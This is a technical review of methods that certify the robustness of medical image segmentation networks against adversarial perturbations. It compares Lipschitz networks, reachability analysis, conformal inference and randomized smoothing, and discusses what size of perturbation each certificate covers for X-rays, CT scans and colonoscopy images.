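The bound is weaker than a certificate would normally be. Fillioux and colleagues estimate L from the gradient at the unperturbed image, and the confidence may change much faster a short distance away. They also use the statistical margin to cover any change in accuracy under attack, but that margin describes how far a sample can differ from its population, not how many labels an attacker can flip. If L were exact, the predicted labels could change only in bins with confidence of one half or less, because in higher bins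 the predicted class would keep more than half the probability.

Fillioux and colleagues tested the method at R = 0.1 on 11 medical classification tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of standardised medical images. On the eight tasks whose test images resembled the training images, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins for the vision transformers they tried. Simpler methods measure calibration on perturbed images and use the result as the bound, which held in less than half of bins.

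However, for the two smaller transformers, the bound failed in about one bin in ten under three of the five kinds of perturbation. If those perturbations stayed within the radius, as the paper indicates, that is twice the 5% error rate the statistical margin allows. The bounds for these two networks were also loose, differing from the measured gap by 0.32 to 0.50 on average. The bound held less often on the three tasks where the test images differed from the training images, and with ResNet-18, an older network, it held in as few as 23% of bins.

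## Certification by Lipschitz networks, reachability analysis and conformal inference

CalCErt relies on an estimate of how fast a network's confidence can change. Lipschitz networks need no estimate because their designers build a limit on the rate of change into every layer. Reachability analysis computes all the outputs that an ordinary network could produce from a set of images. Both methods give guarantees against every perturbation in a stated set, without adding noise or taking a vote. Conformal inference works on much larger networks than reachability analysis does, but its guarantee covers randomly drawn perturbations, so it offers little assurance against an attacker.

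### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A network f is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖2 ≤ L ‖δ‖2

for every image x and every perturbation δ. Here f(x) is the full list of scores, one for each class at each pixel, before the network picks the highest. If the Lipschitz constant L is 1, a perturbation of size 0.1 can change the whole list by at most 0.1, measured by the ℓ2 norm.

Most ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but no known method computes it efficiently. The usual shortcut is to multiply the constants of the individual layers, but if each of 30 layers could double a change, the product would be about a billion and the certified radius would be practically zero. Massena and colleagues instead constrain the weights during training so that no layer can enlarge a change, which keeps the product at 1. They also rescale the signals wherever two branches of the network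 join, since joining them could otherwise enlarge a change.

A pixel's certified radius follows from the gap between its top two scores. The cheapest way to reverse their order is to lower the top score by half the gap and raise the runner-up by the other half. This changes the scores by gap/√2 in the ℓ2 norm, so the perturbation must have a size of at least

R = gap / (√2 × L)

Computing this takes one run of the network. The result has no failure probability, and it applies to the network itself rather than to a smoothed version.

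### One budget for all the pixels

The Lipschitz limit applies to all the scores together, so an attacker who uses part of it on one pixel has less left for the others. *Fast Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, 2026) describes this as a knapsack problem, in which each pixel has a weight and a value and the total weight is limited. Squared changes add up across pixels, so flipping a pixel with radius R adds a weight of R², and an attacker limited to perturbations of size ε has a total limit of ε². Adding up the weights from the smallest radius upward, until the next one would exceed the limit, gives the largest number of pixels that can flip.

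Here is the calculation for five pixels with L = 1:

| Pixel | Score gap | Radius R | Cost R² | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.071 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.141 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.212 | 0.045 | 0.070 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.283 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.354 | 0.125 | 0.275 |

Suppose the attacker's limit is ε = 0.36, so the squared radii of the flipped pixels can sum to at most ε² ≈ 0.130. Every radius in the table is smaller than 0.36, so no pixel can be certified individually. But the squared radii of A, B and C sum to 0.070, and adding D's would raise the total to 0.150. The attacker can therefore flip at most three of the five pixels, and at least two keep their labels. The certificate doesn't identify which two, because the attacker could use nearly all of the 0.130 to flip E instead. Flipping four pixels would take a perturbation of at least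 √0.150 ≈ 0.39.

SegCertify, by Fischer and colleagues, gains nothing from this kind of accounting because it uses equal noise everywhere.

The count is an upper limit, and there may be no image that changes the scores exactly as the calculation assumes. Massena and colleagues ran three segmentation attacks on 500 pet photographs and kept the most damaging result for each photograph. The accuracy under attack was close to the guaranteed accuracy for small perturbations, but the gap widened as the perturbations grew.

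A hospital can use the method without a reference mask by counting how many of the network's own predictions could change. For a predicted polyp, the calculation gives a perturbation size below which no attack can remove 90% of its pixels from the predicted mask.

### Speed and accuracy on street scenes

Massena and colleagues compared a Lipschitz network with SegCertify on Cityscapes images of 1024 × 1024 pixels. Certified pixel accuracy again counts abstentions as errors.

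| Perturbation size | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Network runs | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz | 81.8% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 83.1% | 80 | 62 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 77.3% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 84.8% | 120 | 63 s |

SegCertify's accuracy rises with perturbation size only because the test at the larger size used more noisy copies. A certificate for 0.17 also covers 0.10, so SegCertify could have reached 84.8% at 0.10 by taking about one more second per image. That would have increased its lead at 0.10 from 1.3 to 3 percentage points.

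The paper describes the Lipschitz network as about 600 times faster, but much of that factor probably comes from slow calculations that SegCertify does outside the network. In these tests, each additional run of the network added only 0.05 to 0.12 seconds, so 80 runs account for roughly 4 to 9 of SegCertify's 62 seconds. Computing p-values probably takes most of the rest. If SegCertify used a precomputed table of p-values, the Lipschitz network would still be 40 to 90 times faster.

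The Lipschitz constraint lowers accuracy. When Massena and colleagues trained ordinary and Lipschitz versions of the same architecture (DeepLabV3) for accuracy alone, the ordinary version reached a mean IoU of 0.65 on Cityscapes and the Lipschitz version reached 0.52. That Lipschitz network's score gaps were still too small for useful certificates. The network in the table comes from a different training setting, which lowers accuracy further but widens the gaps.

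Massena and colleagues applied both methods to the same Lipschitz network on pet photographs, and SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz bound did. SegCertify's lead on Cityscapes therefore probably owes more to the accuracy of the network it was free to use than to any weakness in the bound itself. They acknowledge that Lipschitz networks struggle to match smoothed networks that use many noisy copies or a diffusion denoiser.

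Training a Lipschitz network took 2.4 times as long as training an ordinary one with batches of 30 images, but only 9% longer with batches of 100. A bigger obstacle for hospitals is that the method can't certify a product they have already bought, because the Lipschitz constraint must be applied from the start of training. It also excludes models with standard attention layers, such as MedSAM, because those layers have no fixed limit on how fast their output can change with the input.

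### What the polyp certificate guarantees

The only medical test of these networks uses Kvasir-SEG, a public collection of colonoscopy images with outlined polyps, at 256 × 256 pixels. Massena and colleagues report the certified false negative rate, the largest share of a polyp's pixels that any perturbation of a given size could make the network miss. The table shows averages over the test images.

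| Perturbation size | Certified false negative rate | Share of the polyp guaranteed to be found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.612 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 0.768 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 0.871 | 13% |

If the certificate gave exactly these rates for a round polyp 100 pixels across, the pixels guaranteed to be found would fill a disc 62 pixels across at the smallest size and 36 at the largest. A doctor would probably notice either disc, though the guaranteed pixels might be scattered rather than in one piece.

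The certified rate for an individual polyp can be much lower than the average. An average of 0.871 at a perturbation size of 0.3 implies a certified rate of 0.7 or higher on at least 57% of the images. In one example, the network missed 1% of the polyp without an attack, and the certificate limits the loss to 14% at a perturbation size of 0.25. The average perturbation needed to push the rate to 0.7 was 0.42, which is possible only if a minority of polyps require much larger perturbations than the rest.

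Neither the paper nor Massena's later slides give the false negative rate without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the 0.612 comes from ordinary errors. However, the certified rates put an upper limit on the rate without an attack. The calculation first flips the pixels that need the smallest perturbation, so each further equal increase in ε² flips fewer pixels. Raising ε² from 0.01 to 0.04 increased the rate by 0.156. Raising it from 0 to 0.01 is a third of that increase, so it must have added at least 0.052. The rate on unaltered images is therefore at most 0.56, and probably well below that.

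The test leaves out false positives, which would lower the worst-case Dice score further. Even without any, a polyp with the average rates would have a guaranteed Dice score of only 0.56 at a perturbation size of 0.1 and 0.23 at 0.3.

The network processes about 20 images a second, which is nearly fast enough for live colonoscopy. A method that needs a hundred runs per frame would be far too slow.

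### Pushing a set of images through the layers

Reachability analysis works on networks that were not designed for certification. It passes a set of images through a network at once and tracks every output they could produce. Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021) extended it from classifiers to segmentation in *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*.

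A common way to describe the set is a star set, which consists of all the images of the form

x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

Here c is a fixed image, each v is a pattern of change, and linear constraints limit the coefficients α. A pattern can alter one pixel or darken a whole region smoothly, so a star set can describe a scanner artefact as well as arbitrary pixel changes. The calculation then runs as follows:

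1. For a convolution or any other linear layer, apply the layer to c and to each pattern. The result describes the new set exactly, with the same limits on the coefficients.
2. For a ReLU layer, which replaces negative values with zero, find the lowest and highest value that each number in the layer can take. This requires solving two small optimisation problems per number.
3. If a number is always positive, leave it alone. If it is always negative, set it to zero.
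4. If it could be either, replace it with a new variable and add constraints that contain every possible result.
5. At the output, find the range of each pixel's score. If the whole range gives the same label, that label is proved stable.

Suppose a value y can lie between −3 and 1. After the ReLU it lies between 0 and 1, and the method describes it with a new variable β that satisfies β ≥ 0, β ≥ y and β ≤ (y + 3)/4. These constraints allow all the correct results but also some that can never occur. These impossible results can build up from layer to layer until the method leaves a stable pixel undecided. An exact method would treat y < 0 and y ≥ 0 as separate cases, but the number of cases can double with each value that can be either negative or positive.

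Memory is the main obstacle to reachability analysis for segmentation. If every pixel of a 512 × 512 X-ray can change independently, the input set needs 262,144 patterns of 262,144 values each. Stored in full, they take up about 275 gigabytes before the first layer. A typical U-Net's first layer turns one image into 64 feature maps, which multiplies the memory needed by 64. The output is large too. *Semantic Segmentation*, a tutorial for the NNV verification software, gives the example of a 128 × 128 image with 11 classes, which has 180,224 output scores.

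Verification researchers have therefore worked with very small networks. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* included two simplified U-Nets that outline cars in images of 31 × 47 pixels. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, by Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, reports that two leading verification tools, NNV and α,β-CROWN, ran out of memory on full-size networks for lung X-rays and retinal scans, even on a machine with 512 gigabytes.

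### A verified kidney network

In *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, Stuart and Duggirala (2025) applied this kind of analysis to a 3D U-Net that outlines kidneys. They trained it on 30 cases from the public KiTS collection. They shrank the scans from 128 × 128 × 128 voxels to 32 × 32 × 32, which left fewer than 200 kidney voxels in each scan they analysed. The network still contained about 460,000 ReLU operations.

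They tested three kinds of change on three scans. Darkening makes voxels above a chosen brightness nearly black. A patch replaces a small group of voxels. Beam hardening, an artefact of X-ray imaging, makes the centre of a slice look too dark. The table shows some results for one scan.

| Change | Patterns in the starting set | Labels proved to change | Labels undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
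| Darkening, brightest voxel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 45 min |
| Darkening, six bright voxels | 6 | 5 | 0 | 15 h |
| Patch, smallest | 1 | 1 | 0 | 46 min |
| Patch, medium | 3 | 39 | 3 | 159 h |
| Patch, largest | 5 | – | – | more than a week |
| Beam hardening, narrow range | 1 | 27 | 1 | 84 h |
| Beam hardening, wide range | – | – | – | out of memory |

Of the 38 analyses across the three scans, 31 finished, 4 ran for more than a week without a result and 3 ran out of memory. Each finished analysis left at most three voxels undecided. The medium patch changed the labels of 39 voxels, equal to more than a quarter of the kidney's size. Beam hardening also changed labels in slices it was not applied to.

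These tests cover a large, fixed change to the scan plus a small amount of uncertainty around it, so they don't show that tiny perturbations change the network's labels. In the darkening test, for example, a voxel with a brightness of 200 on a scale of 0 to 255 ends up with a value between 0 and 1. The starting sets leave out the unaltered scan. If a set included it, no label could be proved to change, because the unaltered scan gives the original label. In the narrow beam hardening test, the uncertainty was only one unit of brightness, and the calculation still took three and a half days.

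Stuart and Duggirala hope to scale up to scans of 512 × 512 × 512 voxels and estimate that this would require at least a thousandfold gain in efficiency.

### What NNV3 adds for volumes

NNV comes from a group at Vanderbilt University. In *Generative Neural Network Verification in Medical Imaging Analysis*, Johnson, Oguz and colleagues (2024) describe the group's project as an attempt to extend verification beyond classification to tasks such as segmentation and image synthesis. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version, from September 2026. It adds VolumeStar, a star set for videos and 3D scans, and can pass these sets through 3D convolution and pooling layers.

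The published test of VolumeStar used a much simpler task than segmenting a hospital scan. The network classifies four-frame videos of handwritten digits, and the attacker may change every pixel by up to 1, 2 or 3 grey levels out of 255. At each limit, NNV3 proved the label stable for 7 of 10 videos, in an average of less than 40 seconds, and the result was inconclusive for the other three. Tumlin and colleagues note that memory use and running time grow with the number of frames and the frame size. A CT scan can have hundreds of slices, and segmenting it would also require a score for every voxel instead of one label for the whole scan.

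NNV's tutorial *Medical Imaging* shows how to use VolumeStar with networks that classify CT and MRI volumes. It also covers variations that occur in practice, such as changes in contrast and the gradual brightness drift of MRI bias fields. However, its code gives every pixel its own brightness range, so the resulting set includes images in which neighbouring pixels vary independently, which a smooth drift would never produce. A proof for this larger set would still cover real bias fields, but it is harder to obtain. Describing the drift with a few smooth patterns, as Stuart and Duggirala did for beam hardening, would fit it better.

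NNV3 can't yet handle attention layers, which rules out transformer-based models such as MedSAM. NNV3 offers conformal inference instead of a full reachability analysis for segmentation networks of clinical size.

### Calibrating on sampled perturbations

Conformal inference makes predictions about a new random draw from a sample of earlier draws. To certify a mask, Hashemi and colleagues apply it to perturbations of a single image:

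1. Choose a distribution of perturbations, for example all those with an ℓ2 norm up to r, each equally likely.
2. Draw 4,000 perturbations, run the network on each perturbed image and record the scores. The weighted averages of these outputs form a region called the convex hull.
3. Draw 8,000 new perturbations and run the network on those. For each output, find the closest point in the hull and record the remaining error.
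4. Sort the 8,000 errors and take the second largest as a safety margin.
5. Widen the hull by this margin and read off the range of scores for each pixel. Certify the pixel if the whole range gives its original label.

The clipping block finds the closest point in the hull. It replaces a small network that the group had previously trained to imitate the segmentation network, because that small network could handle changes to only a limited number of pixels. Finding the closest point among hundreds of thousands of scores would take too long, so the method first compresses the outputs into a smaller number of typical patterns of variation.

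For each perturbation, the method records the largest scaled error at any pixel. One margin therefore covers the whole mask, and the method doesn't need SegCertify's correction for a quarter of a million separate tests.

With 99.7% confidence, the widened hull contains the output for at least 99.9% of new random perturbations. The confidence level follows from the 8,000 calibration draws. If the hull missed 0.1% of perturbations, we would expect about 8 draws to have errors above the margin, but the margin is set so that only one does. The chance of finding one or none would be about 0.3%.

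Hashemi and colleagues tested two medical networks, each on 200 images. One was a U-Net with 14.8 million parameters that outlines lungs on 512 × 512 pixel X-rays. The other was a smaller U-Net for 304 × 304 pixel scans of retinal blood vessels from the OCTA-500 dataset. Certification averaged 5.6 minutes per X-ray and 9.8 minutes per retinal scan, while NNV's tutorial lists 4 and 3.75 minutes, respectively, for the same networks. No other method described here has produced certificates for unmodified medical segmentation networks of this size.

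The method also appears to be conservative for random perturbations. When Hashemi and colleagues drew a million more perturbations for one street scene, about three fell outside the predicted ranges, while the guarantee allowed a thousand.

### Why a random draw is not an attacker

A certificate that covers 99.9% of perturbations leaves 0.1% uncovered, and an attacker searches for those rather than drawing perturbations at random.

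The difference between random and worst-case perturbations is very large for images. If a pixel's score is a weighted sum of brightness values, random changes mostly cancel out. On a 512 × 512 X-ray, a random perturbation of size r typically moves the image by only r/512 in the most damaging direction. To withstand 99.9% of random perturbations, the pixel's label has to tolerate about three times that distance, or 0.6% of r. A pixel could therefore pass the test at r = 1 and still flip under a chosen perturbation of size 0.006. The chance that a random draw moves even 5% of r in the damaging direction is about 1 in 10¹⁴⁴, so drawing more samples would not help.

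This undermines Hashemi and colleagues' comparison with smoothing. They compared the share of pixels each method leaves uncertified at the same radius, using the same network design on Cityscapes. They took the smoothing results from the study that introduced AdaptiveCertify, the variant that allows broader labels.

| Radius | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Conformal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
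| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.06% |
| 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.07% |
| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.08% |

The radius means different things in the two kinds of test, so their results are not directly comparable, even though conformal inference appears to leave at least 70 times fewer pixels uncertified. To certify a radius of 0.17 against every perturbation, SegCertify adds noise with an ℓ2 norm of about 630 to a full-size colour image. The conformal test only uses perturbations with a norm of up to 0.17. Spread over the image, that is less than a fiftieth of a grey level per value, so unsurprisingly almost no labels change. With noise that weak, SegCertify would probably certify nearly every pixel too, but only within a radius of about 0.00005.

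Hashemi and colleagues point out that the guarantees differ and that their own guarantee assumes uniformly distributed perturbations. NNV's tutorial repeats the percentages without mentioning the difference. Tumlin and colleagues are clearer, and warn that the computed set may omit the outputs of some inputs.

Hashemi and colleagues suggest that robust conformal inference could extend the guarantee to worst-case distributions. Such methods generally allow for distributions close to the sampled one. That would help if scanner noise differed slightly from the test noise, but an attacker who always uses the same carefully chosen perturbation produces a distribution about as far from uniform as possible.

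Conformal inference is better suited to ordinary noise, where the noise in the next scan is a random draw. A hospital could choose a noise distribution that matches its scanner and learn which parts of a mask the noise is unlikely to change. The hospital would not have to retrain the network, but the software would have to output the scores behind each label, and many finished products may show only the mask.

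### The four methods compared

The times in this table come from different computers, image sizes and tasks, so only the large differences between them mean much.

| Method | What it guarantees | What the model needs | Time per image | Medical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Certified pixels keep their winning class under every perturbation within the radius, except for a small chance of a sampling error | Any design, but it must tolerate strong noise or have a denoiser in front | About 1 to 2 minutes for a street scene with roughly 100 noisy copies | Chest X-rays, skin lesions and polyps |
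| Lipschitz network | No perturbation within the limit can flip more than a computed number of pixels | Special layers and training from scratch, without standard attention | 0.05 to 0.1 seconds | Polyps, with 39% of polyp pixels guaranteed to be found at size 0.1 |
| Reachability analysis | Certified pixels keep their label for every image in a chosen set, which can describe scanner artefacts | A small network with supported layers, without attention | 44 minutes to 159 hours for finished runs on a 32 × 32 × 32 scan | Kidneys on three shrunken scans |
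| Conformal inference | With 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of random perturbations leave all certified pixels unchanged | Any design, with access to its scores | 5.6 minutes for an X-ray, 9.8 minutes for a retinal scan | Lungs on X-rays and blood vessels on retinal scans |

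## How large the certified perturbations are, and what they leave out

The largest radius anyone has certified by smoothing for a medical segmentation is 0.67. Whether a hospital should care about this guarantee depends on which changes to a scan fall within that radius.

### Radii in grey levels

An ℓ2 limit lets an attacker choose between a faint change to many pixels and a stronger change to a few. The table converts the three radii of Laousy and colleagues into grey levels out of 255 for a 512 × 512 X-ray.

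| Pixels changed equally | R = 0.17 | R = 0.34 | R = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 87 | 171 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| All 262,144 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

On the 0 to 1 scale, the largest radius is equivalent to a change of 0.0013 per pixel when spread evenly over the whole image, or 0.067 per pixel when spread evenly over 100 pixels. Laousy and colleagues do not specify whether they measured their radii on this scale or on the −1 to 1 scale. If they used the −1 to 1 scale, every number in the table would be half as large.

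Small changes across the whole image can exceed these limits. Brightening every pixel by one grey level produces a change with a norm of 2, three times the largest radius. Hospital X-rays often have thousands of grey levels, and saving one with only 256 moves each pixel by up to half a level. Over a 512 × 512 image, these rounding errors add up to a norm of about 0.58, which is more than the middle radius and most of the largest.

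A standard attack that changes every pixel by 8/255 has a norm of about 16, or 24 times the largest radius. The speckle attack on thyroid ultrasound had a norm of 5.9, nearly nine times the largest radius, on an image with a quarter as many pixels.

Any ℓ2 certificate also gives an ℓ∞ guarantee, but for an X-ray it covers only a third of a grey level per pixel. Another kind of noise is unlikely to help much. *GSmooth* (2022) cites two studies showing that smoothing suffers from the "curse of dimensionality" in the ℓ∞ norm, so the guarantee weakens as the number of pixels grows. In their street-scene study, Laousy and colleagues cite seven papers with negative results about smoothing. These results suggest that high certified accuracy may be hard to reach because large radii need so much noise.

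### What changes in 3D

A CT scan of 512 × 512 × 200 voxels has 52 million values. A radius of 0.67 spread evenly over all of them allows a change of about 0.02 grey levels per voxel. CT brightness is measured in Hounsfield units, with air at −1,000 and water at 0. If the software maps a 400-unit range to a scale of 0 to 1, the same radius allows a change of 0.04 units per voxel. Ordinary scanner noise of 10 units per voxel would have a norm of about 180.

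These averages make the 3D guarantee look weaker than it is. An attacker who wants to alter the segmentation of one lesion would mainly change the voxels around it, because changing slices elsewhere in the body would make no difference. If the changes are confined to a cube 40 voxels wide, the same radius allows a change of 0.7 grey levels per voxel.

Larger images may also tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues argue for photographs. A round lesion 10 voxels across contains about 520 voxels, while a disc of that width in a single slice contains 79 pixels. The lesion therefore stands out from the noise 2.6 times as clearly in 3D, and a 3D model might tolerate 2.6 times as much noise and certify a radius 2.6 times as large. This assumes that the slices are as thin as the pixels are wide, but they are often thicker. This gain also doesn't offset the 14-fold fall in the per-voxel figure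 between one slice and 200, because most of the extra slices show other anatomy rather than the same anatomy in finer detail.

The extra statistical tests are still manageable at this size. With 100 noisy copies and a vote threshold of 0.75, a voxel needs 99 agreeing votes, while a pixel in an X-ray needs 97. A voxel with a true vote share of 99% would pass only 74% of the time with 100 copies, but almost always with 200.

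Computation is the main obstacle. One copy of the scan takes up 210 megabytes, and a first network layer with 32 feature maps would need 6.7 gigabytes, so 3D networks usually process a scan in overlapping blocks. The smoothing theorem still applies, because it holds for any base model. But with blocks 128 voxels wide that overlap by half, 110 noisy copies of the scan would require about 16,000 runs of the network.

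Denoising adds to the computing time. The photograph denoiser has 552 million parameters and would have to run 22,000 times per scan, once for each of the 200 slices in each of the 110 copies. At the speed Laousy and colleagues reached on street scenes, this would take about two hours.

### Changes outside the certified radius

Many of the changes that worry hospitals are much larger than these radii. The norms in this table are rough estimates for a 512 × 512 image with an average brightness of 0.4. The estimates for motion and rotation are based on an organ outline 1,000 pixels long, with a brightness step of 0.3 across it.

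| Change | Approximate ℓ2 norm | Certificate for segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner or protocol (example: brightness drift of 10–20%) | 12 to 24 | None for a full change of scanner |
| Patient motion that shifts the outline by one pixel | 9 | None found |
| Rotation by 1° | 13 | 3D point clouds, but not images |
| Inserted nodule, 10 pixels across and brighter by 0.1 | 0.9 | Only within a small radius |
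| White patch on 1% of the image, over a black area | 51 | Yes, tested on photographs |

The brightness drift is an MRI bias field. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) gives its usual size as 10–20% across the image. Changing scanners can also alter contrast, resolution and noise. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) cites a study of MRI scans from several groups of patients, which found that models performed much worse when scanners and protocols differed from those in the training data.

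Changes in contrast can harm segmentation more than noise does. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a network on microscope images and found that blur, noise and compression lowered its scores only modestly. The strongest contrast change lowered the Dice score to 0.88 and boundary Dice, which scores only the region near the edge, to 0.26. A smoothing certificate for small pixel changes does not cover a contrast change of that size.

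### Smoothing over transformations

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies classifiers against such changes by randomising the transformation instead of the pixels. For brightness, it brightens or darkens the whole image by a random amount many times and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. The proof works as before, except that the radius is a limit on the brightness shift.

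A certificate against uniform shifts can cover perturbations with very large ℓ2 norms. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.1 and at least 75% of the votes agree, the certificate covers any uniform shift up to 0.067. On an X-ray, a shift of that size has an ℓ2 norm of 35, about 50 times the largest radius in the medical study. However, the certificate doesn't cover attacks that change the pixels in any other pattern.

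The method works most easily for brightness, contrast, blur and shifts in position, because applying one of these changes twice has the same effect as applying it once at a different strength. Rotation is harder because it requires estimating pixel values between the original ones, which introduces small errors. Li and colleagues tested a large sample of angles and calculated how much the errors could grow between the sampled angles. On ImageNet, they certified the correct label for 30.4% of photographs under any rotation up to 30° in either direction. *DeformRS* (2021), which also certifies classifiers, extends smoothing to deformations in which each pixel can move by a different amount.

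Fischer and colleagues point out that SegCertify can use these transformations in place of pixel noise. They tested it on labelling the parts of objects in 3D point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points on its surface. The network labelled 77% of points correctly without a certificate, 69% with a certificate for rotations up to about 5°, and 61% with one for rotations up to about 10°, although it had not been trained for rotation.

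Even these guarantees are doubtful for rotations about several axes. The proof requires that two successive rotations equal one rotation by the sum of their angles. This holds for rotations about one axis, but when the axes differ, the result depends on the order of the rotations.

In a point cloud, each label moves with its point, but when a medical image rotates, the tissue moves to different pixels, so the mask should rotate too. A useful certificate would have to compare each original label with the one at the tissue's new position. Breathing and other patient motion require the same comparison, and motion during a scan can also leave streaks or ghost images that no simple deformation describes.

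Changes in brightness and contrast don't cause this problem because the tissue stays where it is. A developer could run SegCertify on randomly brightened or darkened X-rays with little extra work, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

Certifying against MRI bias fields should also be possible. A smooth field can be written as the exponential of a pattern with a few adjustable coefficients. Applying two such fields in a row adds their coefficients, which is the property the proof needs. *VNN-COMP 2022* included bias fields with 16 parameters in its verification tasks, but only for a model that classifies small photographs.

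### Why an inserted lesion sets a limit

A certificate large enough to cover an inserted lesion would be a fault, because the model should mark a realistic nodule that someone has added to an X-ray. This attack relies on the model working correctly, so the hospital needs to protect the file itself, for example with a digital signature.

The same reasoning limits the radius any certification method can achieve without missing lesions. The nodule in the table has a norm of 0.89. If a model certifies the nodule's pixels as background in the healthy image and as nodule in the altered one, the two radii can't add up to more than 0.89. Otherwise, some image would lie within both radii, and the same pixel would need two different labels. If the radii are equal, neither can exceed 0.44.

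A radius of 0.67 is therefore too large for this nodule. The limit is far higher for large organs. Erasing one lung from an X-ray might take a perturbation with a norm of about 60, so a lung model could in principle be certified at a radius dozens of times larger than any certified so far.

### Certificates against patches

A patch attack overwrites one rectangle of the image. Similar obstructions can occur without an attacker, such as a metal implant on an X-ray or a reflection in a colonoscopy image. Yatsura and colleagues certify segmentations against patches with demasked smoothing, which hides parts of the image, uses an inpainting network to fill in the missing content, and segments the results.

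One version, called recovery, aims to produce the right label despite the patch. It divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five copies, each showing a different fifth of the columns. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it affects at most two copies. If the model gives a pixel the same label in all five copies, at least three of those labels will stay the same after an attack, so the majority vote will too.

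The other version, called detection, only raises an alarm. It makes copies of the image, each with a different column hidden, so that at least one copy hides the patch completely. It then compares the ordinary segmentation with the segmentation of every copy and flags each pixel where they differ. If an attack changes the label of a certified pixel, the comparison is guaranteed to reveal it.

The table gives the results on ADE20K, a set of everyday photographs with 150 classes.

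| | Detection, 1% patch | Recovery, 0.5% patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels certified with the correct label | 64% | 46% |
| Mean IoU without an attack | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| False alerts on correctly labelled pixels | 20% | – |
| Certified share of each class, all classes | 33% | 13% |
| Certified share of each class, large classes only | 57% | 41% |

Detection keeps the ordinary mask, so it does not reduce accuracy, but a doctor would see alerts on a fifth of the correctly labelled pixels. Recovery halves the mean IoU because each copy shows so little of the image. Both are fairly fast. Recovery takes about 11 seconds of graphics card time per photograph, and detection takes about 18.

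Yatsura and colleagues did not test medical images, and small lesions would be a serious problem for their method. On a 512 × 512 X-ray, the columns for a 0.5% patch would be 36 pixels wide, so a nodule 10 pixels across would be visible in only one or two of the five copies. If the inpainting network filled the gaps in the others with healthy lung, the vote would remove the nodule from the mask. Detection would keep the nodule but would probably raise an alert on it, because at least one copy would hide it. The method is better suited to large organs, but the inpainting network would still need to be trained on medical images, because Yatsura and colleagues used one trained on photographs of places.

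### Noise shaped by similar images

Niazi and colleagues' manifold smoothing doesn't need a list of transformations. It adds noise only along the differences between an image's 500 nearest neighbours, and the noise is stronger where the neighbours differ more. The table compares the method with standard smoothing on photographs of faces. The network was trained without noise and labelled 95.3% of pixels correctly before smoothing.

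| σ | Certified accuracy, standard | Certified accuracy, manifold | Mean IoU, standard | Mean IoU, manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.8% | 94.7% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 90.5% | 94.0% | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 26.9% | 84.3% | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| 1.00 | 27.0% | 67.8% | 0.02 | 0.36 |

The gap at σ = 0.5 is misleading because standard smoothing usually adds more noise than manifold smoothing at the same σ. Manifold smoothing multiplies σ by the spread of the similar images in each direction, which is usually small. On a related task, deciding whether a face is smiling, Niazi and colleagues found that the noise at σ = 0.5 had a norm of about 194 with standard smoothing and 30 with manifold smoothing. When they reduced the noise in standard smoothing to match, its certified accuracy rose from 45% to 80%, compared with 91% for manifold smoothing.

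If the same ratio holds for segmentation, manifold smoothing at σ = 0.5 should be compared with standard smoothing at about σ = 0.08. Based on the table, standard smoothing would then probably certify about 91% of pixels correctly, compared with 84.3% for manifold smoothing. The choice of directions may matter more at higher noise levels. In the smile test at σ = 1.0, manifold smoothing reached 86%, while standard smoothing with matched noise reached 47%.

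The certificate also leaves out nearly all the directions in which an attacker could change an image. The images in the smile test had about 150,000 values, and 500 neighbours can differ from one another in at most 499 independent directions. The certified set doesn't extend in any other direction, so it excludes even the smallest change there. A random perturbation would have 99.7% of its squared size in those other directions. A gradient attack isn't random, but nothing restricts it to the directions in which faces differ.

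The proof uses the original image's neighbours for both the original and the changed image. In practice, a hospital has only the image it receives, which may have different neighbours. If those neighbours change the noise used in the vote, the guarantee does not cover the result.

Niazi and colleagues want to cover changes such as a slightly larger or smaller lesion. That makes sense for a classifier that only detects whether a lesion is present. In segmentation, the mask should change size with the lesion, so guaranteeing that the labels at the lesion's edge stay fixed would preserve an error. Finding enough similar images could also be difficult, since JSRT has only 247 X-rays.

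### Whether small certificates matter to patients

A critic could reasonably say that a guarantee against changes of a third of a grey level per pixel has no clinical meaning. Published attacks and most of the ordinary image changes that cause failures are many times larger. Smoothing also lowers accuracy, and it may prevent only errors that an ordinary network would hardly ever make.

The certificate guarantees protection against any future attack within its radius. This protection is more valuable for small regions than the per-pixel average suggests. At the largest radius, it rules out any successful attack that changes a 10 × 10 square by up to 17 grey levels per pixel, which a radiologist might notice. A much larger radius would make the model miss faint nodules. But the guarantee covers only certified pixels, and for the clavicles and polyps, too few pixels are certified at the largest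 radius to guarantee a useful mask.

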